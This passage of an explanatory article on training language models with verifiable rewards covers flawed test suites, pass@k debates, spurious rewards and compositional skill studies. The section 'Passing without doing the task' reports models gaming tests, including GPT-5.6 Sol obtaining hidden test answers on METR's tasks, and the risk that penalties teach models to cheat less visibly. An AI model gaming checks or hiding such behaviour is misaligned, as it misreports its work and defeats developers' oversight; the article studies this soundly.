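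Someone also has to write the key and decide what counts as matching it. A nurse may reasonably round 11.25 millilitres to 11.3, and another correct attempt may be written as "11¼", but a crude verifier that accepts only "11.25" will reject both. If one of the two right attempts in the group of eight fails for this reason, it gets −0.38, like the six wrong ones, while the other gets +2.65. The model then learns to write decimals as well as to calculate doses. That is harmless here, but an error in the key would matter more.

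People must also decide how much partial success is worth. Agashe and colleagues gave 1 point for the right answer to a puzzle and 0.2 for correct formatting. For programs in Q, they gave credit in proportion to the number of tests passed, plus a bonus of 2 for passing all of them. A program that passes four tests out of five therefore earns 0.8, and one that passes all five earns 3. Partial credit doesn't necessarily lead to full success. With the ordinary version of GRPO, the model learned to write valid Q but usually didn't solve the problem.

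A task like explaining a diagnosis to a patient has no short correct answer to compare attempts against. A developer can instead write a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain, and have another language model mark the attempts against it. The rubric's author decides in advance which features to approve or disapprove of. The marking model is also a program, but it has to interpret those features, unlike a program that compares two numbers.

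DeepSeek's helpfulness reward for R1 shows how this can work without any human rater seeing the answers. The researchers had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, choose the better answer in each of many pairs, and trained the reward model on 66,000 of the results. Because model judges can favour an answer for its position or length, the researchers ran each comparison four times with the answers in random order, kept only the pairs with a clear preference, and made sure that the preferred answers were not generally longer than the others. DeepSeek-V3's choices presumably also reflect the preferences that went into its own training, so people's approval may still have reached R1 through DeepSeek-V3.

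People's approval can also influence a model before RLVR starts. Tulu 3's verifiable-reward stage began with a model that had already been trained on preferences with DPO, and a penalty discouraged it from drifting too far from that starting point. The Tulu team used PPO, which is older than GRPO and needs a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. They got the best results when this network started out as a reward model trained on preferences. People's approval therefore influenced the training, even though the reward didn't depend on it. R1-Zero avoided this by starting from a base model.

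### When the tests are wrong

A reward that doesn't depend on people's approval can still be inaccurate. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows how hard it is to write reliable checks. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix real problems in open-source software without seeing the tests used to check its fixes. To create the set in 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500.

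In the later audit, OpenAI took the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The audit found serious flaws in the tests or the description of at least 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. For example, one problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the problem, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered things that weren't in the description, such as two further bugs that the original programmer fixed at the same time.

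OpenAI picked problems that its model often failed, which are likely to include flawed ones, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 problems, or about 16% of all 500, which is still a lot for a set that experts had already screened by hand.

The audit also found that passing a test may not require much skill. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks, which means they had seen these in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

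SWE-bench Verified is an exam, so the audit is not direct evidence about the tests that companies use in training. But tests for programming tasks in RLVR also determine which solutions count as correct, and a developer who needs many thousands of them can hardly have six engineers examine each one. If tests with the `get_annotation` fault were used for training, they would reward a model for remembering or guessing the name and push it away from equally good solutions that use a different name, without the engineer who wrote the tests intending it.

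### Passing without doing the task

A test can also accept wrong work. If a hard task has a loophole, GRPO may reinforce its use quite strongly. Suppose that seven honest attempts fail and one attempt passes the tests without solving the problem. The dishonest attempt gets +2.65 and each honest one gets −0.38. On an easy task, where most honest attempts pass, exploiting the loophole would bring little or no advantage. This may partly explain why Greenblatt saw the most cheating on very difficult tasks, although his observations don't show what caused it.

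METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that cheating could change a result completely. It tests models on programming tasks and estimates the "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. The suite has over 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some cases the model obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer.

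METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | far beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Someone has to decide which successes are legitimate to get the lowest figure, so human judgement corrects the automatic score. A model trained on the automatic score alone would have been rewarded for every undetected cheat.

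The result does not prove that RLVR taught GPT-5.6 Sol to cheat. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, and it did not compare the model before and after a particular stage of training. A confidentiality agreement also gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Penalising a model whenever someone notices it cheating could also teach it to cheat less noticeably. A reward that depends on what a rater notices has the same weakness. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI and METR to see it. METR would be more worried about a future model that showed much less of this behaviour, because that model might have learned to evade detection.

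### Right answers, guesses and reasoning

Kalai and colleagues found that ordinary tests give models an incentive to guess. That incentive remains in training on checkable tasks, even if the verifier never makes a mistake. Under Tulu 3's rewards, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 1 point on average, while "I don't know" always earns 0. In GRPO with the usual rewards of 1 and 0, an honest "I don't know" gets the same negative advantage as a confident wrong dose, and unlike scores on an ordinary test, these scores change the model's parameters.

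A penalty for wrong answers would change the incentive. If a right answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10, the same guess would lose 8 points on average, and guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50%. A developer can set this threshold anywhere by changing the penalty, and it should probably be much higher for doses of medicine.

It is less clear how much models learn to guess this way. Tulu 3's scores on PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, barely changed after RLVR, going from 29.3% to 29.1% for the smaller model and from 46.3% to 46.5% for the larger. But PopQA counts only matching answers, so its scores don't distinguish a wrong guess from an admission of ignorance. Although the incentive to guess is certain, its effect depends on the model and the rest of its training.

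The final answer is also weak evidence about the reasoning behind it. One of the two right attempts at the syrup question might state that 18 × 15 is 280 and still end in 11.25. Every token in that attempt would get +1.73, including those in the false statement. Over many questions, sound steps should lead to right answers more often than unsound ones, so we might expect the reasoning to improve anyway.

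Yu and colleagues tested part of this expectation on 40 kinds of puzzle and maths task, mainly with a small Qwen model of 3 billion parameters. To measure whether the written reasoning affected the answer, they cut the reasoning off at successive points and made the model answer at once. If the probability of its final answer hardly changed, the answer was in effect fixed before the reasoning was written. They also removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, with and without the original question. If GPT-4o mini gave the same answer both times, they counted the reasoning as sufficient on its own.

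RLVR generally made the model more accurate, but on 19 of the 40 tasks the reasoning came to matter less to the answer, and on 17 it became less sufficient. Importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy increased by more than 50 percentage points. The researchers then trained the model to answer without writing any reasoning. On tasks where the reasoning had ended up both unimportant and insufficient, this worked about as well as training with reasoning, or slightly better. On the others, training with reasoning gave accuracy that was 18 percentage points higher on average.

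These results are from small models, and neither measure shows whether the steps are logically valid. Some of the puzzles may not need written reasoning, in which case the answer is no worse if the reasoning doesn't influence it. That lack of influence is still a problem for anyone who wants to check the work, such as a parent who reads three lines about milligrams and assumes that the dose came from them.

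The problem seems fixable, at least on this scale. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which the model's reasoning was particularly poor and, before RLVR, trained the model on worked explanations by a stronger model, o3-mini. With 64 explanations, the reasoning mattered much more to the answer after RLVR, and accuracy was also higher than without them. Adding either of their two measures to the reward also improved the reasoning without lowering accuracy. The reward for sufficiency, however, depends on what another language model can work out from the text, so the verifier no longer checks only the answer.

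## How much of the skill was already in the base model?

GRPO gets no training signal from a question that the model never answers correctly, so RLVR has to build on occasional successes. If RLVR mostly makes those successes more frequent, it is eliciting a skill that came from pretraining. Researchers test this by giving the base model far more attempts at each question than any user would and checking whether at least one is right.

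### One right answer in k attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. Taking exactly k attempts at each problem gives a noisy figure. Researchers therefore take a larger number of attempts, n, count the right ones, c, and calculate how often a random selection of k attempts would include a right one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

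C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n, so the fraction is the share of selections that contain only wrong attempts. In the syrup example, two of the eight attempts were right. There are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to choose four of the eight, and C(6, 4) = 15 of these contain no right attempt, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%. Pass@1 is the share of right attempts, 25%. Pass@k for a whole test is the average over its problems.

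Pass@1 and pass@256 can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test. After training, it has a 60% chance on four fifths of the problems and no chance on the rest. Training then raises the expected pass@1 score from 2% to 48% but lowers pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 independent attempts, from about 99% to 80%.

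| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 48% |
| 8 | 15% | 80% |
| 64 | 73% | 80% |
| 256 | 99% | 80% |

The base model overtakes the trained one when each gets 80 attempts per problem. The trained model is the better choice for a single answer, but training has also made it unable to solve a fifth of the problems.

### The base model catches up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported this kind of crossover in maths, programming and problems that include pictures. In maths, it compared base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion) with versions that other researchers had trained using GRPO. The six maths tests ranged from GSM8K to competition problems. Each model made 128 attempts per problem on most of the larger tests and 1,024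 on two small competition sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then passed them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. The programming results looked similar, and luck is an unlikely explanation for those because a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by guessing.

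They also checked which problems each model could solve. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Their list of programming problems shows the same pattern, except for one problem that only the trained model solved.

The base model could still be reaching these answers by a different route. To check this, Yue and colleagues measured the base model's perplexity on the trained model's solutions. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so a low value means that the model predicts the text well. The base model's perplexity on these solutions was about the same as on its own more typical solutions. This suggests that RLVR had selected a kind of solution that the base model already tended to write. But the check covered only two AIME problems, with 16 solutions from each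 model per problem, so it is weak evidence that all of the trained model's reasoning was already in the base model.

Distillation gave a different result. It trains a smaller model on solutions written by a stronger one, using the same next-token training as SFT. DeepSeek had distilled R1 into Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the distilled model scored clearly above the base model at every k that Yue and colleagues plotted. In terms of Karpathy's textbook, the worked examples extended what the student could do, while the practice problems made existing abilities more reliable. However, R1, which wrote the worked examples, had itself been trained extensively on practice problems.

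Yue and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with six reinforcement learning algorithms, including GRPO and PPO, to see whether a better algorithm would help. On 821 held-out competition problems, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to between 23.8% and 28.1%, depending on the algorithm. All six scores were still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, which Yue and colleagues treat as a rough upper limit on what RLVR could achieve.

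These results are less uniform than the paper's summary, which has base models consistently ahead at large k. On the held-out problems, the base model's pass@256 was 69.1%, and three of the six trained models scored slightly higher. On MATH500, all six did. The longer GRPO run shows a clearer loss:

| GRPO steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
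| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, before most of the loss in pass@256. In this run at least, stopping training early could have kept most of the benefit of RLVR with little loss of coverage.

### Which crossovers are real?

Small differences at large k depend on a few hard problems, so they can easily arise by chance. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) retested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. It counted a crossover as established only if the data supported both a lead for the trained model at some small k and a deficit at some larger k. All four models from the earlier study appeared to fall behind, but only one met this standard, and only narrowly. After a correction for the number of comparisons, none of the nine did. The crossovers may still be real, because a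 test with 1,000 problems often can't detect losses this small.

The limit on answer length also affected the result. Base models tend to give long-winded answers, and an answer that runs out of tokens before it finishes counts as wrong. For DeepScaleR-1.5B, Yang found no crossover with a limit of 8,000 tokens and a statistically supported one at 32,000. At the lower limit, the starting model ran out of tokens in 31% of its attempts, compared with 12% for the trained model.

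He then used the higher limit on 1,060 competition problems, none of which were in DeepScaleR's training set. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their starting model somewhere between 11 and about 60 attempts. DeepScaleR was 7.6 points ahead with one attempt and 2.0 points behind with 128. The evidence did not show that either of two models with 7 billion parameters fell behind. The starting models in all four comparisons had already learned from R1's solutions, so these results are about what RLVR adds to a distilled model rather than to a plain base model.

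Yang's own training runs started from a plain base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. He tested the models on 3,000 new problems, allowing up to 4,096 attempts at the hard ones. Four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than it did at 4,096. The evidence that the base model truly overtook them was strong for only one of the four. A version trained by SFT on 1,405 problems with written solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout and solved 24 more problems at 4,096 attempts. This fits Yue and colleagues' result on distillation. However, SFT improved the chance of a correct first answer only about half as much as GRPO did.

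The whole loss came from 2% to 3% of problems, on which the trained model settled on a wrong answer and repeated it. On average, hard problems became easier. Problems that the starting model had solved only once, and that the trained model could still solve, typically became several times easier. Yang describes two AIME problems that the starting model solved equally often, in 14 of 128 attempts. After RLVR, the trained model solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none.

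Training against an answer key made the model better on most problems, but on a few it made wrong answers almost impossible to correct. In one of these cases, the model identified the overlap it had to account for, then questioned that step and returned to the simpler calculation. It gave the same wrong fraction, 89/125, in 125 of 128 attempts. In a test on nine problems that the model persistently got wrong, it reached the right answer only 17% of the time even when given the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution.

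Yang's comparison and Yue and colleagues' study both cover models of up to 32 billion parameters, which are much smaller than R1. The results may not carry over to the largest models or to much longer training.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can score higher on pass@k through lucky guesses, especially when k is large. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random in that range would get a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. A language model can also rule out implausible numbers, so it should need fewer attempts.

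Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) base their reply on this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. One of their examples is a problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The base model assumed that the rhombus was a square and put the centre in the wrong place, but it still reached the right answer, 480, so ordinary pass@k counts the problem as solved.

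Wen and colleagues propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K ("CoT" stands for "chain of thought", the model's written reasoning). It uses the same formula as Pass@K, but counts an attempt as right only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so another language model, with 8 billion parameters, judged each one three times. They reported results under three rules, which required at least one, most or all of the verdicts to be favourable, and inspected some of the difficult cases themselves.

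Their main comparison was between Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR on about 17,000 maths problems. The base model caught up on the ordinary measure, as Yue and colleagues had found, but on the stricter measure the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The lead was especially large on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data ended.

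On these two tests, the correction removed the crossover. It made much less difference on MATH-500 and AMC 2023. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, perhaps because it was trained only on maths problems with whole-number answers. A second pair of models, which started from a model distilled from R1, showed no clear difference at large k on AIME, even with the stricter measure.

Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection about guessing, and their check is evidence against it. They read the solutions to the hardest problems that the 7-billion-parameter base model had solved. On GSM8K, 24 of 25 problems had at least one sound solution. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, five of six did, not counting an ambiguous case. Their trained model did no better on either benchmark. The sample is small, but people rather than a language model judged the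 solutions.

The automatic judge may also have been biased towards the trained model. Its instructions were to look for missing steps and incomplete justification as well as errors. A base model that writes briefly could therefore fail even when its idea is correct, whereas RLVR often makes models write out more of their work. The rhombus solution is wrong by any standard, so guessing clearly inflates the base model's score. It is harder to say how much of the gap on AIME comes from guessing and how much from style.

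Wen and colleagues used ordinary pass@k for programming, where models are less likely to pass by guessing. AceReason-Nemotron, a 7-billion-parameter model, stayed ahead of its starting model on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated programming test. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite with other models on the same kind of test. The results may differ because of how the developers trained these models, and the disagreement is a reason not to treat either result as a general law of RLVR.

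Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding right answers should improve reasoning. Suppose that 20% of a model's attempts use correct reasoning, that correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time, and that faulty reasoning does so 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.44. GRPO's formula gives correct reasoning an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.26)/0.44 = +1.5 and faulty reasoning an average advantage of (0.1 − 0.26)/0.44 = −0.4. Training therefore makes correct reasoning more common, even though the verifier checks only the final answer.

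But this argument holds only if the model produces some correct reasoning from the start, and if that reasoning leads to right answers more often than faulty reasoning does. Wen and colleagues attribute both to pretraining. Their theorem therefore explains how RLVR could make rare good reasoning common, which is close to what Yue and colleagues mean by more efficient sampling. The two groups disagree mainly about whether the trained model also reasons its way to answers that the base model could only guess.

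### Rewards that carry no information

If the skill is already in the model, then even a poor reward might be enough to bring it out. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested an extreme version of this idea by replacing the correct rewards with almost useless ones. Shao and colleagues report these gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, in percentage points:

| What the reward was based on | Gain |
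|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, but training on a single problem | 26.0 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| The format of the answer, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Training with random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards, and training on a single problem produced about nine tenths. One problem can't contain most of what MATH-500 tests, from algebra to geometry, so the training must have brought out something the model already had, or at least added something other than new mathematics.

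Random rewards can have a consistent effect because GRPO limits how far one step may move a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, random rewards on average push a token's probability back up after it falls by more than 20%, and back down after it rises by more than 20%. But a token with a probability of 0.85 can't rise by 20%, since that would take it to 1.02, so only the upward push can apply. The model therefore becomes more likely to do what it already usually does. Shao and colleagues argue that this favours useful habits from pretraining, such as Qwen's tendency to reason in computer code.

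Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a less flattering explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, that Qwen's training data included the test. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a maths test released after Qwen2.5, Qwen's rate of exact completion fell to zero.

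They then generated arithmetic problems with five or ten steps that could not have been in any training data. Correct rewards led to steady improvement on these problems, random rewards to unstable training without reliable gains, and reversed rewards to a collapse. The correct reward gave partial credit for close answers, because the model would rarely have matched the long decimals exactly. The model trained with correct rewards did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained one. The content of the reward may matter little when the model has memorised the answers and a lot when it hasn't, so the result with random rewards does not show that the content is unimportant.

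Part of the gain may come from adapting to the chat format rather than from better mathematics. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse on MATH-500 when they had to use the standard chat format. Much of the apparent improvement from RLVR only restored the scores they had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores reported in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised scores. They argue that training meant to improve reasoning should at least do better than putting a few solved examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

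It is also unclear whether contamination explains the gains from random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, notes that the gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025 and that Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse. But it leaves the question open, citing evidence that the bias from GRPO's limit is too small to explain the gains and that some models outside the Qwen family do improve. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained a version of OLMo-2 on strings of random tokens, with rewards decided by a coin toss. The results differed sharply depending on whether a maths instruction came with the string. Since the rewards contained no information about correctness, that difference had to come from the prompt and from what the model had already learned.

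The contamination also affects the evidence on pass@k. Given 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-7B completed about a third of the AMC problems and 13% of the AIME 2024 problems word for word. Yue and colleagues used both sets. A base model that finds an answer once in 1,024 attempts may have recalled it rather than worked it out. Newer problems avoid this difficulty, which strengthens Wen and colleagues' result on AIME 2025.

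### Better answers without any training

If RLVR mostly makes a model's better answers more frequent, changing how answers are sampled from the base model might do the same. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Their method resembles the lower temperature that improved the chess models, but it sharpens the probabilities of whole answers rather than individual tokens.

Nobody can list every possible solution to a real problem, so the method repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer and tends to keep versions to which the base model assigns a higher probability. It needs no training, answer key or verifier, but it needs more computation for each answer. On single attempts at maths, programming and science questions, it came close to models trained with reinforcement learning and sometimes beat them. Its answers also varied more between attempts than theirs did.

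This seems to me stronger evidence for elicitation than a high pass@256, because the method has to produce a single answer, without anyone picking the right one out of hundreds. Like a majority vote, however, the method makes results worse when the most probable solution is wrong.

### What one success in 256 is worth

If a base model has a 2% chance of getting the syrup question right, about five of 256 attempts will give the correct answer, 11.25 millilitres. A developer with the answer key can find those five and reinforce them, as RLVR does. A parent without the key would have to choose among all 256 answers, and picking the most common one would not help if the model gave 2.25 millilitres fifty times.

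A trainee who reads an X-ray correctly once in every fifty attempts has not learned to read X-rays, even though he would score 99% on pass@256. Raising his success rate to 60% would count as teaching him by any ordinary standard, even if he could already have stumbled on each diagnosis. Pass@k can show that the right answer was within the model's range, but not whether the model could recognise it.

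A failure at k = 256 also doesn't prove that a problem is beyond a model. If the model solves it once in a thousand attempts, it has a 77% chance of failing all 256, but only about a 2% chance of failing 4,096. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random tokens would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. A claim that a skill was "already in the base model" should therefore state how many attempts the model needed.

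## Can training on checkable tasks build skills the base model lacked?

The argument for a ceiling starts with GRPO, which learns nothing from a question when every attempt at it fails. *MInTRL* (2026) makes the broader point that, with a limited number of attempts, training proceeds as if right answers too rare to appear earned no reward. RLVR should therefore be unable to teach a model to solve problems that it almost never solves already.

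But this argument treats each question separately. The model uses the same parameters for every question, so practice on questions it sometimes solves also changes its answers to those it never solves. A model might learn the parts of a hard problem from easier ones, begin to solve the hard problem occasionally, and then earn rewards for it. In this way, training may be able to raise the limit on what the model can solve at any given moment.

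### Getting the steps right

The simplest way to raise a model's chance of solving a problem is to make each step more reliable. Suppose a problem has five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, and there is a 73% chance that 128 attempts will all fail. If training raises the success rate per step to 70%, the model solves the problem with probability 0.7⁵, or about one time in six. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers this calculation as an explanation of how RLVR creates new abilities.

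Wang and colleagues tested whether training can build new skills, using four symbol systems with their own rules of calculation. In one, each letter stands for a number from 0 to 25 and sums wrap around after Z, so A,C,Z combined with B,B,C gives B,D,B. Models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families practised on 12,800 problems with a single operation, then took a test of 800 problems with two to five operations. The researchers counted an ability as new if a model failed a problem in all 128 attempts before training and solved it in at least 12.5% of attempts afterwards. Of the problems that the models had never solved before training, 22.6% met this standard, and the average success rate on those was about 60%.

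Someone who thinks that RLVR only elicits skills can reasonably reply that a model that fails 128 times could still have a true success rate of up to about 2%. Wang and colleagues also describe RLVR as amplifying steps that the model could already perform. The two sides therefore agree on what happened, but Wang and colleagues call the result a new capability because a model that practically never reaches the end of a problem can't solve it in any useful sense.

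Practice on single steps also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had mastered, while the Qwen models mostly kept their earlier skills.

### Putting the steps together

A model can be good at every step of a task and still fail to combine the steps. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) built an experiment to separate skill at individual steps from skill at combining them. They wrote 25 short functions that transform a string of characters and gave the functions meaningless names. For example, `func_16` removes adjacent duplicate characters, turning "aab" into "ab", and `func_15` puts each character between angle quotation marks.

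In the first stage, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the code of each function and had it write out predictions of the function's output. They kept the correct predictions, deleted the code from the prompts, and trained the model on these edited examples, so that it had to learn what each function did from its name. This is rejection fine-tuning, a kind of SFT that uses a model's own correct answers.

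The second stage used nested functions. Given `func_15(func_16("aab"))`, the model had to work out that the inner function gives "ab" and the outer one «a»«b». It never saw the code again, and GRPO rewarded only the correct final string. The researchers used one set of functions for these exercises and a different set for the test, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising combinations. They compared three kinds of second-stage training:

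| Second-stage training | Accuracy on two nested functions | Accuracy on three nested functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | 2.6% at most |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs of nested functions also helped with deeper nesting. Accuracy on four nested functions rose from 1% to about 15%, although the model had never practised on more than two. Next-token training on correct solutions to the same pairs produced almost none of this improvement.

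Greater reliability on single functions can't explain the difference. After reinforcement learning on single functions, the model got about 90% of them right. If problems with three functions had only required getting each function right, it would have solved about 73% of them (0.9³), but it solved almost none. Yuan and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classify the mistakes. More than half of the answers ignored the nesting, and over a third misunderstood it. After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, no answers ignored the nesting, and most of the remaining mistakes were about what a single function does.

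The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given whole numbers into an expression that equals a target. Yuan and colleagues first taught a model the basics of Countdown through next-token training, after which it solved 17% of puzzles with three numbers. They then used reinforcement learning only on string functions, not on Countdown. Training on single functions raised the score to about 20%, and including nested ones raised it to 35%. A model that had practised on nested functions but never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

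To check whether the skill was new, Yuan and colleagues gave the model up to 1,024 attempts before and after reinforcement learning. On problems with one or two functions, the trained model's lead shrank as the number of attempts grew, as in Yue and colleagues' results. With five functions, the lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suspect that earlier studies missed this because they trained and tested models on problems the base models could already solve, so the training provided little incentive to learn anything else.

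Defenders of the elicitation view can object to this experiment in two ways. Llama's pretraining data surely included a great deal of computer code, which is full of nested function calls, so the model may already have known how to handle them. The first stage, which trained the model on single functions only, may also have taught it to treat every question as one about a single function. Reinforcement learning on pairs would then have partly restored an ability that the first stage had suppressed. Neither objection seems decisive to me, but researchers can't rule them out using a model that starts from ordinary pretraining.

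Other tasks show the same gap between knowing the parts and combining them. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used operations on data structures such as lists and search trees. A single operation might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero. A sequence might then delete the first item and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. Training on single operations mostly improved performance on single operations and did little for sequences, while training on sequences improved both. The gap was widest on tasks that required the model to work out several branches and merge the results. All the models were nearly perfect at the single steps of these tasks, but as the problems grew, the accuracy of the model trained only on single steps soon fell to almost zero.

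He and colleagues say this happens because errors accumulate over a long sequence and because the later steps involve situations that rarely occur in single-step exercises. Wang and colleagues' success with single steps therefore looks like a special case. Their models presumably already knew how to work through a chain of sums, so they only needed to get better at each step. The models in the other two studies also had to learn to carry one result into the next operation.

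### Building a shortcut

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model from scratch so that they knew what its training data contained. The model learned an invented language of 20 symbols. Each rule of the language lets the model replace a symbol with a string or the string with the symbol, such as b with dff or dff with b. The pretraining text was random chains of these replacements, applying one rule at a time.

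In the reinforcement learning stage, the model received a long word and had to contract it to a single symbol. The reward was 1 if the steps were properly written and connected and the last symbol was right, and 0 otherwise. Answers were limited to 256 tokens, and the ordinary solutions to the harder problems were a few steps too long to fit. The model could solve those problems only by taking shortcuts that had not appeared in pretraining. For example, if ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, the model can go from bae to a in one move instead of two.

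The researchers gave the pretrained model 1,024 attempts at each of 16 problems per level of difficulty. It solved none at the two hardest levels, which puts its average success rate on them below about one in 10,000. During reinforcement learning, the model first got better at single steps and only later began to combine them. By roughly the 12,500th iteration, shortcuts that merged successive steps were more common than single steps. After training, the model solved problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts.

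Rejection fine-tuning worked faster at first but then stalled. The researchers could see why because they could check every step against the rules. The reward didn't require each step to be valid, so an attempt could reach the right answer and still contain an invalid move. Suppose such a move appears in one of two successful attempts and in five of six failures. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on successful attempts, so it learns to copy the move. GRPO also learns from the failures, so it pushes the move up once by 1.73 and down five times by 0.58, for a total of about −1.15. Ignoring failures may also be why rejection fine-tuning did so badly on Yuan and colleagues' pairs. This doesn't contradict the good results of distillation, where the solutions come from a stronger model.

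A defender of elicitation could argue that with more than 256 tokens, the pretrained model might have solved some of the hard problems by ordinary steps, so reinforcement learning added a shorter method rather than access to the answer. Abdulsalam and colleagues also agree that the ingredients came from pretraining. When they made contractions less likely to follow one another in the pretraining text, the model never reliably developed shortcuts, and adding more contractions without putting them in longer runs did not help. But the researchers generated all the pretraining data, so they know it did not contain the shortcuts themselves.

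They then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, on simplifying logic circuits. The model first learned single simplifications from examples. The harder circuits again needed shortcuts to fit within the limit, and the model rarely solved them even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 57 of 160 circuits within 16 attempts, always with at least one valid shortcut. The researchers also checked nine test circuits for a shortcut that the training had neither shown nor required, and the model used it correctly in seven. This is hard to explain if the model had only memorised rewarded moves.

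### When every attempt fails

In the examples so far, the models could start from easier exercises that they sometimes got right. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, studied problems where the model had no such successes. They turned Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, into a small programming language and wrote new puzzles for it. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote no fully working program in 128 attempts per puzzle.

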